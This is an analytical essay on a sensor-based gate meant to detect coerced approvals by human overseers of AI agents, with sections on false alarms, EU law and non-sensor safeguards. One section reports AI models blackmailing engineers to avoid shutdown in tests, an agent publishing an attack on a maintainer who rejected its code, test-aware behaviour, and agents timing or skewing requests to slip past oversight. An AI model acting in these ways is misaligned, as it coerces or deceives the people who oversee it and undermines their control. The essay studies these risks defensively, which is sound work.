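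Extra signals still help remove errors specific to one sensor, such as those caused by a loose strap. To get past the limit, a designer needs evidence from outside the overseer's body. The National Research Council thought that combining a polygraph with other kinds of screening might improve detection, but found no serious studies of such combinations. It also found essentially no evidence on whether a polygraph adds information that other methods miss.

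### When nearly every alarm is false

The company gets about 40 alarms each working day, and someone has to review them. A true alarm would come about once every 14 months. A reviewer who clears 40 harmless alarms a day will probably start to clear them without much thought, which is reasonable given her experience. If she properly examined only one alarm in five and cleared the rest, the gate's effective sensitivity would fall from 85 to 17 per cent, even if she recognised every true alarm she examined.

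Police forces have faced the same problem with burglar alarms. In Boulder, Colorado, officers answered 4,915 alarms in 2014 and 2015, and ten were genuine, according to the City of Boulder's *Reducing False Alarms*. The Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* reports about 13,000 alarm calls in 2023, with a crime confirmed in fewer than 4 per cent. Seattle's officers no longer respond when a sensor is the only evidence. In a letter to alarm companies, published by KIRO 7, the police chief cited scarce resources and the "very low probability" of a crime.

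Most forces have not gone that far. The Security Industry Association's *Some Cities Are Requiring Alarm Verification for Response* (2024) reports that Seattle was only the 19th of 18,000 US agencies to adopt such a policy in 24 years, and that 11 agencies tried it and gave it up after complaints and worries about crime. The association represents companies that sell alarms, but its figures show that people may keep answering unreliable alarms for decades, particularly when they fear missing a real one. The figures don't show how carefully people answer them.

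Seattle police still respond to panic and duress alarms because a person sets them off on purpose. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing likewise recommends exempting these alarms from checks before police respond, as long as alarm companies are not allowed to pass off ordinary alarms as duress alarms. A bodily-signal gate is meant to detect duress, but like a motion sensor, it goes off without anyone deciding to trigger it. If its refusals were sent to police as duress alarms, police would soon have reason to distrust alarms labeled as duress.

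Even alarms that people trigger deliberately can produce so many false reports that responders no longer want them. In the early 1990s, Wells Fargo put emergency buttons on several cash machines in Oakland, California, at the request of the police. The Federal Trade Commission reports that the buttons produced 500 alarms in less than six months, none of them genuine, and that the police then asked the bank to remove them. The manufacturer later changed the button to work only after a customer had inserted a card, and said this greatly reduced false alarms, but Wells Fargo did not want it back.

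### When the gate stays silent

Nearly all approvals that pass the gate will be freely given, mainly because duress is rare. A gate that never refused any of the company's 100,000 approvals would be right 99,999 times. When the working gate passes an approval, the chance that it was given under duress falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 600,000.

A stricter threshold for raising an alarm makes the absence of one even less informative. In the National Research Council's example, 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy. At the friendly threshold, chosen to spare loyal staff, 8 of the 9,959 employees who pass are spies, or about 1 in 1,245, so the agency learns almost nothing about anyone who passes.

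The weakness matters most when somebody has grounds to doubt an approval. If an investigator thinks an overseer was equally likely to have been coerced or free, a silent gate still leaves a 1 in 7 chance that she was coerced. That figure assumes she belongs to a group in which the gate catches 85 per cent of coerced overseers. Coerced overseers who have grown used to a threat may set off the alarm no more often than free ones do, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 and silence provides no evidence about coercion.

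The committee worried that officials who trusted the polygraph too much would relax other precautions, and the same could happen with a gate. Suppose a company has a colleague question each overseer about large payments, which exposes 30 per cent of coerced approvals. If the company drops this practice because the gate seems to make it unnecessary, and the gate catches only 20 per cent in real use, the company will miss more coerced approvals than before, despite having paid for sensors.

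## Whether an AI agent could choose or create the moment of approval

The error rates in the previous section rest on the assumption that requests arrive regardless of the overseer's state. But in many systems, the AI agent that needs an approval also decides when to ask for it, how often to ask again and how to describe the action. It may also exchange messages with the overseer for hours beforehand. All of this can affect her judgement and physiology, so the agent may influence what the gate measures, even if nobody intended it to.

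An agent's behaviour can lead to an unsound approval in four ways. Only one of them, a threat, puts the overseer under duress, and the other three can leave her calm.

| Route | Why the approval is unsound | Arousal to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | She approves to avoid a harm | Often high at first, but it may fade |
| Persuasion or deception | She accepts a misleading case or false facts | Little, because nothing seems wrong |
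| Fatigue and habit | She approves without properly reading the request | Low |
| Choice of timing | The request reaches her when she is judging badly | Depends on the moment |

An approval can be sound even if the agent persuaded the overseer to give it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers evidence and leaves people free to weigh it, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason. It treats deception as a kind of manipulation but coercion as separate, because coercion restricts a person's options. A safeguard shouldn't stop agents from arguing for their proposals, because an overseer's approval is sound if the agent convinced her honestly.

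### Threats

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests in which AI models from many developers faced ethical dilemmas in fictional workplaces. Some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's May 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time, and that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the same test.

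The 96 per cent figure comes from scenarios that researchers designed to give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail real people. Because the engineers were fictional, the tests can't show whether a real overseer would have believed a threat, given in or become alarmed. The models were also trying to prevent a shutdown, not to get an action approved, though a model that makes threats for one purpose could presumably make them for the other.

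The later score of zero is limited evidence too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the fuller version of the follow-up, reports that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly on scenarios that closely resembled the test. In experiments, such training lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving results on separate tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models. The zeros from those later models are better evidence, because Anthropic did not train them on near-copies of the test. It used other material, such as conversations in which the model advises someone facing an ethical dilemma, and this improved behaviour more widely.

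A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents awareness of being tested. Suppressing that activity could have other effects, so 7 per cent isn't necessarily the model's true rate, but the zero clearly depended on the test conditions. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods can't yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own.

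The nearest real case involved a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Like an overseer, he decided whether to accept an AI agent's code. When he refused it, the agent published an article attacking him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his post on The Shamblog, describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. Activity records show that the agent published the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, which he takes as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. When he wrote the post, he did not know whether the person running the agent had told it to retaliate.

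The maintainer answered publicly the same day, so the pressure did not produce an approval. The attack also came after his refusal, whereas a coercive threat comes before the decision and attaches a penalty to refusing. But the next maintainer who receives code from such an agent might remember the article and approve the code to avoid a similar one. That maintainer would be under duress even if the agent had not written to them.

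An overseer who receives a threat from an agent will probably become alarmed, with the exceptions described earlier, such as freezing and habituation. But the agent has to send the threat through a computer, so an operator who records and screens its messages might find the threat itself, which would be far better evidence of duress than a fast pulse. Screening works only on channels that the operator can monitor, and an agent with open internet access has many others.

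### Persuasion and deception

Researchers have studied AI persuasion much more thoroughly than AI threats, because they can ethically do it to real people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some opponents also received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81.2 per cent, compared with an ordinary human debate. Converted to a probability, the odds of 1.812 to 1 are

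1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

so GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise in odds runs from 26 to 161 per cent.

The study became known as evidence that AI can tailor its arguments to individuals, but that evidence is now weaker. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error. With the error fixed, the difference between GPT-4 with personal facts and GPT-4 without them is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07).

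Much larger experiments also found that personal information adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Using personal information increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and never by more than 1 point. A model told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be persuasive. More than a third of one model's effect remained after a month. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a request is sound because it is detailed.

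*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

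The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A designer could limit how much an agent may write to an overseer. This would probably reduce the agent's influence, but the AI under these limits was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

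Other experiments found smaller effects or none. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a test with 5,267 people found no evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) recruited 450 people to decide how much of a possible 97-pound lottery prize to give to charity, and another 150 to act as advisers. Neither advice from ChatGPT nor advice from another person changed how much people gave. This may be because ChatGPT was giving advice, whereas the AI in Hackenburg's study, which did affect donations, was raising funds.

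None of these trials tested experts deciding whether to approve a technical action. The participants were mostly members of the public giving opinions on policy, with no duty to check anything and no blame if they were wrong. An engineer can inspect the command that an agent proposes, and may know enough to spot a false claim. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), but this only compares AI with human persuaders and doesn't show whether experts resist both. An expert might become easier to persuade after the agent has been right hundreds of times.

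Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing decisions with consequences. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, including what they did with money. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Counting manipulative phrases in an agent's messages would therefore be a poor way to tell whether the agent had misled the overseer.

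*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model tried during an evaluation to persuade people to accept malicious code, and that nobody has yet systematically studied this kind of threat to oversight. The persuasion trials were run online without sensors, so there is also no direct evidence of how AI persuasion affects the body. But an overseer who believes a reassuring explanation has little reason to be alarmed, and the calm but deceived overseer from the first section would pass any gate that tested for fear.

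### Fatigue and habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they do read some requests critically. But people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the rejections are weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

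Anthropic therefore ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent of testers who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

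The automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. Both stopped another 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

These numbers come from a company explaining why it decided to ask users for fewer approvals. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the early and late figures come from different people, and those who had answered 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the drop, but the published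 figures don't establish it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on the "irony of automation", an older idea from research on factories and aircraft. As a machine handles more of the routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, and so is least prepared when something goes wrong. The paper collects other people's evidence and does not measure the effect itself. Its authors accept that people might adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, but respond that a search engine only returns results to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise.

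A bodily-signal gate could make this problem worse. LICET's baseline comes from people sitting calmly, and an overseer who clicks through requests without thinking probably resembles that baseline more closely than one who reads them with care. Suppose careful reading raises each of LICET's five signals by half a standard deviation, and habitual clicking leaves them at their resting values. Under the assumptions used earlier, a distance limit of 2.5 would refuse 42 per cent of the careful approvals and 28 per cent of the careless ones. The half standard deviation is an invented figure, but with any rise from concentration the gate would refuse a larger share of careful approvals than of careless ones, and overseers who wanted to get their work done would soon learn not to concentrate.

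LICET might refuse someone who was almost asleep, but most careless approvals probably come from people who are awake and slightly bored.

### Timing

Someone who can choose when to ask doesn't need to change the overseer's state, because her state already varies during the day. Suppose she is in state s for a share w of the requests she receives, and catches a share c of unsound requests in that state. Her average catch rate is

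C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

An operator who tests the overseer on ordinary requests measures her catch rate, C, for the ordinary mix of states. Whoever controls the timing of requests can change the shares, w, that reach her in each state, and so change C, even if she is no less careful in any particular state. In Anthropic's test, the average catch rate was 13.6 per cent. It would fall to about 5 per cent if every dangerous request came late in a long session, assuming fatigue caused the difference between early and late requests.

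The same reasoning applies to the gate's sensitivity. A threatened overseer may be visibly shaken in the morning but only drained by the evening, so a sensitivity measured in the first hours after a threat would overestimate how well the gate detects duress when a request arrives later.

An agent can also affect the conditions of approval through the number of requests it makes. If it asks for permission 60 times in an afternoon, it helps create the conditions under which the overseer reads the next request, even if it had no plan to do so and simply needed many permissions.

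Researchers who design phone reminders study when people are receptive, meaning able and willing to deal with a prompt. Receptive people answer, but they won't necessarily agree or judge badly. Someone with a free minute between meetings may review a request better than someone in the middle of another task.

Sensors can help time a prompt. In Hoemann and colleagues' study, phones prompted volunteers when their heartbeats changed suddenly, although the heart patterns gave little indication of what people were feeling. An agent with access to an overseer's pulse could therefore time a request quite precisely to a change in her body, but much less successfully to a state of mind. Time of day and the number of requests she has already answered might be better guides to her attention, and an agent could track both without a sensor.

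Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could use timing to hide problems from her. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files, but it does not show agents choosing when to ask for approval. They also describe how a similar result could arise without intent to deceive. If developers count approvals as successes when training the next version of a system, training may favour whatever gets approved, including summaries that are easy to skim. Timing could presumably improve approval rates too.

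No published experiment is known to have tested whether AI agents time approval requests according to an overseer's state, or whether they would learn to do so if they received readings from the overseer's body. The reasons to guard against it are the general effect of selection and the weak performance of tired reviewers, and the precautions take fairly little effort.

### Separating the agent from the gate

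LICET sends the agent the reason for each refusal and a rating of the overseer's coercion risk. The agent needs neither, and over hundreds of requests they would give it a record of when the overseer passes and fails. A safer design would send the readings to a separate system that only the operator's security staff can open. The agent would receive the same "not approved" message whether the gate had refused or the overseer had said no. The overseer's own device could alert her if the strap was loose.

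Developers would also have to keep the readings, and the reasons for refusals, out of the data they use to train agents. Otherwise the next version could learn the information that was withheld from the first.

The separation should also work in the other direction. LICET takes its description of each action from the agent that proposes it. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code uses only the user's messages and the commands themselves, so that what the agent writes about its actions can't lead to a bad decision. According to Anthropic, the check performed worse on a set of real overreaching actions when it could also read the agent's text and the results of its commands. Without that extra material, it still missed 17 per cent of the 52 actions in the set, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. A human overseer often needs an explanation,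 but separate software could show her what the action would change before she reads the agent's argument.

An operator could take the choice of timing away from the agent by putting a queue between it and the overseer. The agent would submit a request, and a separate program would deliver it at a random time within a set period. Requests would then reach the overseer in her ordinary mix of states, and error rates measured on ordinary requests would apply again. Some actions, such as shutting down part of a power grid, can't wait. The operator could allow urgent requests to skip the queue, but would have to count them, because an agent could label every request urgent.

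A queue doesn't reduce the number of requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting clear limits within which an agent may act without asking, and grouping related actions so that an overseer can judge them together. They also recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and task rotation, and say that whoever approves an action shouldn't benefit from it. An operator could occasionally plant an error in a request to check whether overseers are still paying attention. Anyone who misses it could take a break or move to other work. Such tests measure attention far more directly than pulse readings do, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse this kind of monitoring to judge staff performance.

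Repeated requests for approval need a limit because each attempt gives the gate another chance to miss duress. If the gate detects duress in 85 per cent of readings from coerced overseers, and the readings are independent, the probability that at least one coerced approval gets through in n attempts is 1 − 0.85ⁿ. Repeats also help overseers who are not under duress, because a gate that wrongly refuses them 10 per cent of the time is unlikely to do so on every attempt.

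| Attempts allowed | Coerced approval gets through | Honest approval fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% |
| 2 | 28% | 1% |
| 3 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 56% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 80% | almost never |

Readings taken a few minutes apart are not independent, so repeated attempts would help both honest and coerced overseers less than the table suggests. Waiting longer between attempts makes the readings more independent, which helps honest overseers, but it also gives coerced overseers more time to calm down.

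Claude Code has a limit of this kind. After the automated check refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a human takes over. The limit works partly because the check wrongly blocks only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. LICET's distance limit would refuse about 28 per cent of calm approvals. If the readings were independent, about 2 per cent of honest requests would fail three times in a row. An overseer who handled 20 requests a day would reach the three-refusal limit every two or three days, and someone else would have to decide what to do with the request.

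## Legal limits and safeguards that do not read the body

European Union law often doesn't allow an employer to install a bodily-signal gate, especially one that protects only money. Part of the legal test is whether something less intrusive would do the same job, so the alternatives matter legally as well as for security.

### The European ban on reading workers' emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act but left this ban unchanged, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

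The ban probably covers a gate that tries to detect fear. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give "emotions" a broad meaning and include heartbeats and electrocardiograms in the biometric data that can be used to infer them. "Workplace" is also broad enough to include contractors and virtual workspaces, so it covers an overseer who approves requests from home. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that uses heart rate to monitor mood, which counts as emotion recognition even if only the wearer sees the result.

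Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so an employer may use AI to detect a drowsy driver. LICET's blood-oxygen and drug checks probably count as measuring physical states too. Its distance score is harder to classify, because it measures departure from a resting baseline without naming an emotion. Pereira could argue that this is a physical state, but the European Commission says employers may not generally monitor stress levels, and it treats measuring anxiety through stress as prohibited in most cases. A gate that also reported a "coercion risk" would be even harder to defend as a physical measurement.

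The ban may cover a duress detector even though coercion is not an emotion, because the sensors can detect duress only through fear. The Commission also reads the ban as covering intentions, although Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, and LICET's stated purpose is to close an "intent gap". It is unclear, however, whether LICET is an AI system under the Act, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. LICET compares the result of a fixed formula with a fixed limit, but it estimates part of the formula from each overseer's data. The exclusion would not apply to a stress detector based on machine learning.

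The safety exception covers life and health but not "property against theft or fraud", so a European bank couldn't rely on it to use AI to detect a cashier's fear in order to protect transfers. The Commission allows a bank to use AI cameras to look for signs that a customer is about to commit a robbery, provided the system doesn't track employees.

A hospital or a power company has a better case for monitoring its overseers, since a coerced approval there could kill someone. The Commission's closest example is a worker whose stress creates a specific danger around machines or chemicals. That example doesn't settle whether an employer may monitor an overseer at a desk to protect patients or the public. The employer would also have to show that the monitoring was strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would serve the same purpose. This would be difficult to show for LICET, which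 nobody has tested on coerced people.

The guidelines don't bind courts and don't mention duress sensing. Outside work and education, for example when a customer approves a payment by her own AI agent, emotion recognition is legal but "high-risk". The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. The 2026 guidelines on these systems were still a draft when Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) described them, and a final version was expected before the duties start.

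### Health data and lie detectors

A gate that the AI Act did not ban would still have to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone. LICET's electrocardiogram check uses biometric data to identify the overseer, so that data gets the extra protection. Its drug rules produce health data, because a refusal marked PHARMACOLOGICAL_ANOMALY can reveal that she takes a medicine. It is less certain whether an unexplained distance score is health data.

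The Commission says that employers who rely on the safety exception will also need consent under data protection law. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually give valid consent, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer would therefore have to show that the overseer freely agreed to be monitored before checking for duress.

These rules may change, because the Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the amendments would weaken workers' rights. Uber drivers have used the current right of access to defend themselves against the company, and an overseer could use it to find out why a gate kept blocking her.

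In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most private employers from giving lie detector tests. Federal regulations define a lie detector as a device used to help someone form an opinion about a person's honesty. A gate that only measures how far an overseer is from calm does not assess honesty, so it is probably not a lie detector, even though its sensors resemble a polygraph's.

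Small changes could make the gate a lie detector under the legal definition. It would be testing the overseer's honesty if it asked her "Are you acting freely?" and used her pulse to judge the answer, or if managers later used her readings to decide whether she had helped a thief. Adding voice stress analysis would be enough on its own, because the regulations cover it whether or not anyone draws a conclusion about honesty. An employer investigating a theft may sometimes request a polygraph test, but the eCFR allows no other type of lie detector. The US Department of Labor lists a civil penalty of $26,262 for violations.

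Government employers are exempt from the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, so the Pentagon can polygraph its staff to look for leakers. The Americans with Disabilities Act may be a greater obstacle to a gate, because it restricts medical examinations of employees, and a sensor that detects heart drugs seems to qualify as one.

### Five alternatives

Security designers have other ways to stop a coerced approval, and none of the five below requires a sensor on the overseer.

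| Safeguard | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Secret duress code or silent alarm | An overseer willing to use it, and responders who take it seriously | The coercer notices, or she is too afraid to try |
| Second independent approver | Someone the coercer can't identify or reach | The coercer threatens or deceives both people |
| Compulsory delay | Someone who can cancel the action and knows it is pending | The action is urgent, or the coercer can wait |
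| Call-back through another channel | Contact details recorded in advance | The coercer is listening, or has rehearsed her answers |
| Limit on what one person can authorise | Software that adds up related actions | The coercer splits the demand or threatens several people |

A duress code looks like a normal password or PIN but silently raises an alarm, even if the overseer's pulse is normal. If half of coerced overseers use the code and 1 in 10,000 uncoerced approvals contains it by mistake, an alarm multiplies the odds of duress by 5,000, against 8.5 for the gate in the earlier example. In the imaginary company with one coerced approval in 100,000, about one duress-code alarm in 21 would be real, compared with one in 11,800 for the gate.

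A coercer who knows about the duress code could demand both it and the real code, then enter one at random. If the system accepts several duress codes, the overseer can give him two of them and withhold the real one. But she has to remember them while frightened and trust the people who respond. There is little field evidence that this works. Banks told the Federal Trade Commission for its 2010 report that they had never installed emergency PINs at cash machines, and the emergency buttons in Oakland produced only false alarms.

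Organisations have used second approvers for longer. The US armed forces don't let anyone work alone with a nuclear weapon, and require each of the two people present to be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. The rule still depends on people doing the checks. In 2007, several Air Force crews skipped them, and a bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear missiles that its crew thought carried no warheads.

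Criminals can also coerce both people. In December 2004, robbers in Belfast held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage. The two men went to work the next day as instructed, and that evening they helped the robbers take about 26.5 million pounds from the vault. Two-person control failed because the robbers knew which two people they needed. It can also fail without any threat. In February 2025, hackers changed what approvers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit saw on their screens, and several people approved a transaction that let the hackers take about 1.5 billion dollars.

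A second approver should therefore work elsewhere, review the action in separate software, and be chosen too late for the coercer to find them. They should also decide before seeing anyone else's decision. Mitchell and colleagues describe evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Seeing a colleague's approval first may well have the same effect.

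If an action needs approval from both of two people, either can block it by refusing, but it also stalls if one is ill. If it needs approval from any two of three people, work can continue when one is ill, but a coercer can target the two who are easiest to pressure, and the third cannot block the action by refusing.

Call-backs work best against impersonation. In 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup sent fraudsters about 25 million dollars after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Calling the finance director on a number from the company's own records would probably have exposed the fraud. Calling an overseer who is being threatened is less useful, so it is often better to phone the client who supposedly asked for the action.

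Limits on what an overseer can authorize cap the loss from coercion, though they don't detect it. If she can release at most 10,000 dollars a day, a coercer who controls her for 20 working days gets at most 200,000 dollars. Limits may also protect the overseer, because a criminal who knows about them has less reason to threaten her. They don't help with actions that can't be divided, such as deleting a database.

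### One threatened overseer

Suppose an overseer works for a company that stores cryptocurrency for clients. On Monday he receives a photograph of his daughter's school and a message saying she will be hurt unless he approves a certain withdrawal on Thursday. On Thursday an AI agent asks him to approve that withdrawal, a transfer of 10 million dollars that nobody can reverse once the network confirms it.

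If the only safeguard is a gate that reads bodily signals, the outcome depends on how three days of dread have affected the overseer. If his readings are close to his baseline, the gate approves the transfer and the money is gone within minutes. If he is visibly shaken, the gate blocks the transfer, and the coercer learns that it failed before anyone has protected the child. The coercer may then order another attempt or decide that the overseer tricked him.

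An overseer can use a duress code to raise the alarm even if he looks calm. The screen shows a normal confirmation while the company freezes the transfer and calls the police. But transfers appear on a public ledger, so the coercer can soon see that no money has moved. The overseer knows this and may decide that using the code is too dangerous.

With a second approver and a 24-hour delay, the overseer can do what the coercer demanded. He approves the withdrawal, and the request goes to a colleague whose name he doesn't know and who works in another city. The colleague phones the client, hears her say she never asked for a withdrawal, and refuses it. The coercer may still be angry, but he has less reason to blame the overseer. If the colleague is fooled and approves, the overseer has a day to find a safe moment to tell someone, and the company can still cancel the withdrawal.

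This combination doesn't depend on the overseer being afraid or brave at the moment of approval. It can still fail if the coercer also controls the client, or if the overseer never dares to speak. A delay could also prolong a kidnapping by a day if a gang is holding a family until the money arrives.

Using the duress code together with the delay solves the problem of the public ledger. If every large transfer takes 24 hours, the coercer expects to see no movement on the first day, and a secretly frozen transfer looks like any other. The police then have most of a day to reach the daughter. This works only if the company also delays large transfers that nobody suspects.

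### Approving and stopping

All of these safeguards make it harder to approve an action, but making it harder to stop one could be disastrous. An overseer who presses an emergency stop has probably just seen something terrible, so her physiological signals are likely to show alarm. Applying LICET's distance limit to emergency stops would block nearly all of those made by badly frightened people.

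The difference comes from the costs of the two possible errors. Let C be the cost of obeying a coerced command and F the cost of ignoring a free one. Ignoring the command makes sense only if

odds of duress > F / C

For the 10-million-dollar transfer, C is 10 million dollars. If F, the cost of a delay, is 100 dollars, odds of duress of 1 to 100,000 are enough to justify holding the transfer. Suppose instead that obeying a coerced stop would cost a factory 50,000 dollars in lost production, while ignoring a genuine one would cause 50 million dollars of damage. Ignoring the stop would be justified only if the odds of duress exceeded 1,000 to 1. A bodily signal could hardly provide that much certainty, particularly in an emergency, when overseers who are not being coerced are frightened too.

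LICET checks actions proposed by an AI agent, so it wouldn't affect a separate stop button unless a developer connected the two. The danger is greater when the agent itself proposes the shutdown, as in the power grid case. If the gate treats every refusal as safe, a frightened overseer can't approve the shutdown that would prevent a larger failure.

Coercers can also force an overseer to stop a system, for example a hospital's ventilation or a bank's fraud monitoring, so not every stop order should pass without checks. A better rule is to let any overseer order a short, reversible pause regardless of her pulse, but to require full approval to restart the system or make the shutdown permanent. Where even a pause could kill someone, as with a power grid, the operator has to work out in advance which state is safest.

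Mitchell and colleagues note that the human oversight the AI Act requires for high-risk systems includes the ability to intervene and override. A gate that took this ability away from frightened overseers would also be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

### Signals as a reason to check

The best remaining use of bodily signals is to help people choose which approvals to check. After an unusual reading, a trained colleague would look for evidence that doesn't come from the overseer's body, for example by phoning the client or examining recent messages. The reading alone would not be grounds for refusing the action or labelling the overseer as coerced.

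Few workplaces would benefit from sensors. If a company has only 100 serious approvals a year, a three-minute check on every one takes five hours in total, so sensors are unnecessary. If it has 100,000 small ones, the losses prevented probably won't cover the cost of the checks. Physiological signals might help companies between these extremes, which have too many serious approvals to check them all.

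The colleague's check must not reveal that a sensor prompted it. If the colleague phones only after an alarm, a coercer will learn that a call means the sensor has raised one. The company should therefore also check some approvals at random, using the same script for both kinds of check. The results should stay with the security team, and nobody should discipline the overseer for an unusual reading, or she will have a reason to hide illness and fear.

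The company would first need a silent trial of the sensors that includes grave decisions. It should drop the sensors if they pick out coerced or otherwise unsound approvals no better than random selection would. Because real duress is rare, much of that evidence would have to come from staged threats, which have the weaknesses described earlier. The company should never skip a check because a reading is normal.

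Overseers should also be able to decline the sensor and have a person check their approvals instead. In the EU, offering that choice would weaken the employer's case for the sensor, because if human checks protect those who decline just as well, the employer can hardly show that the sensor is strictly necessary for everyone else.
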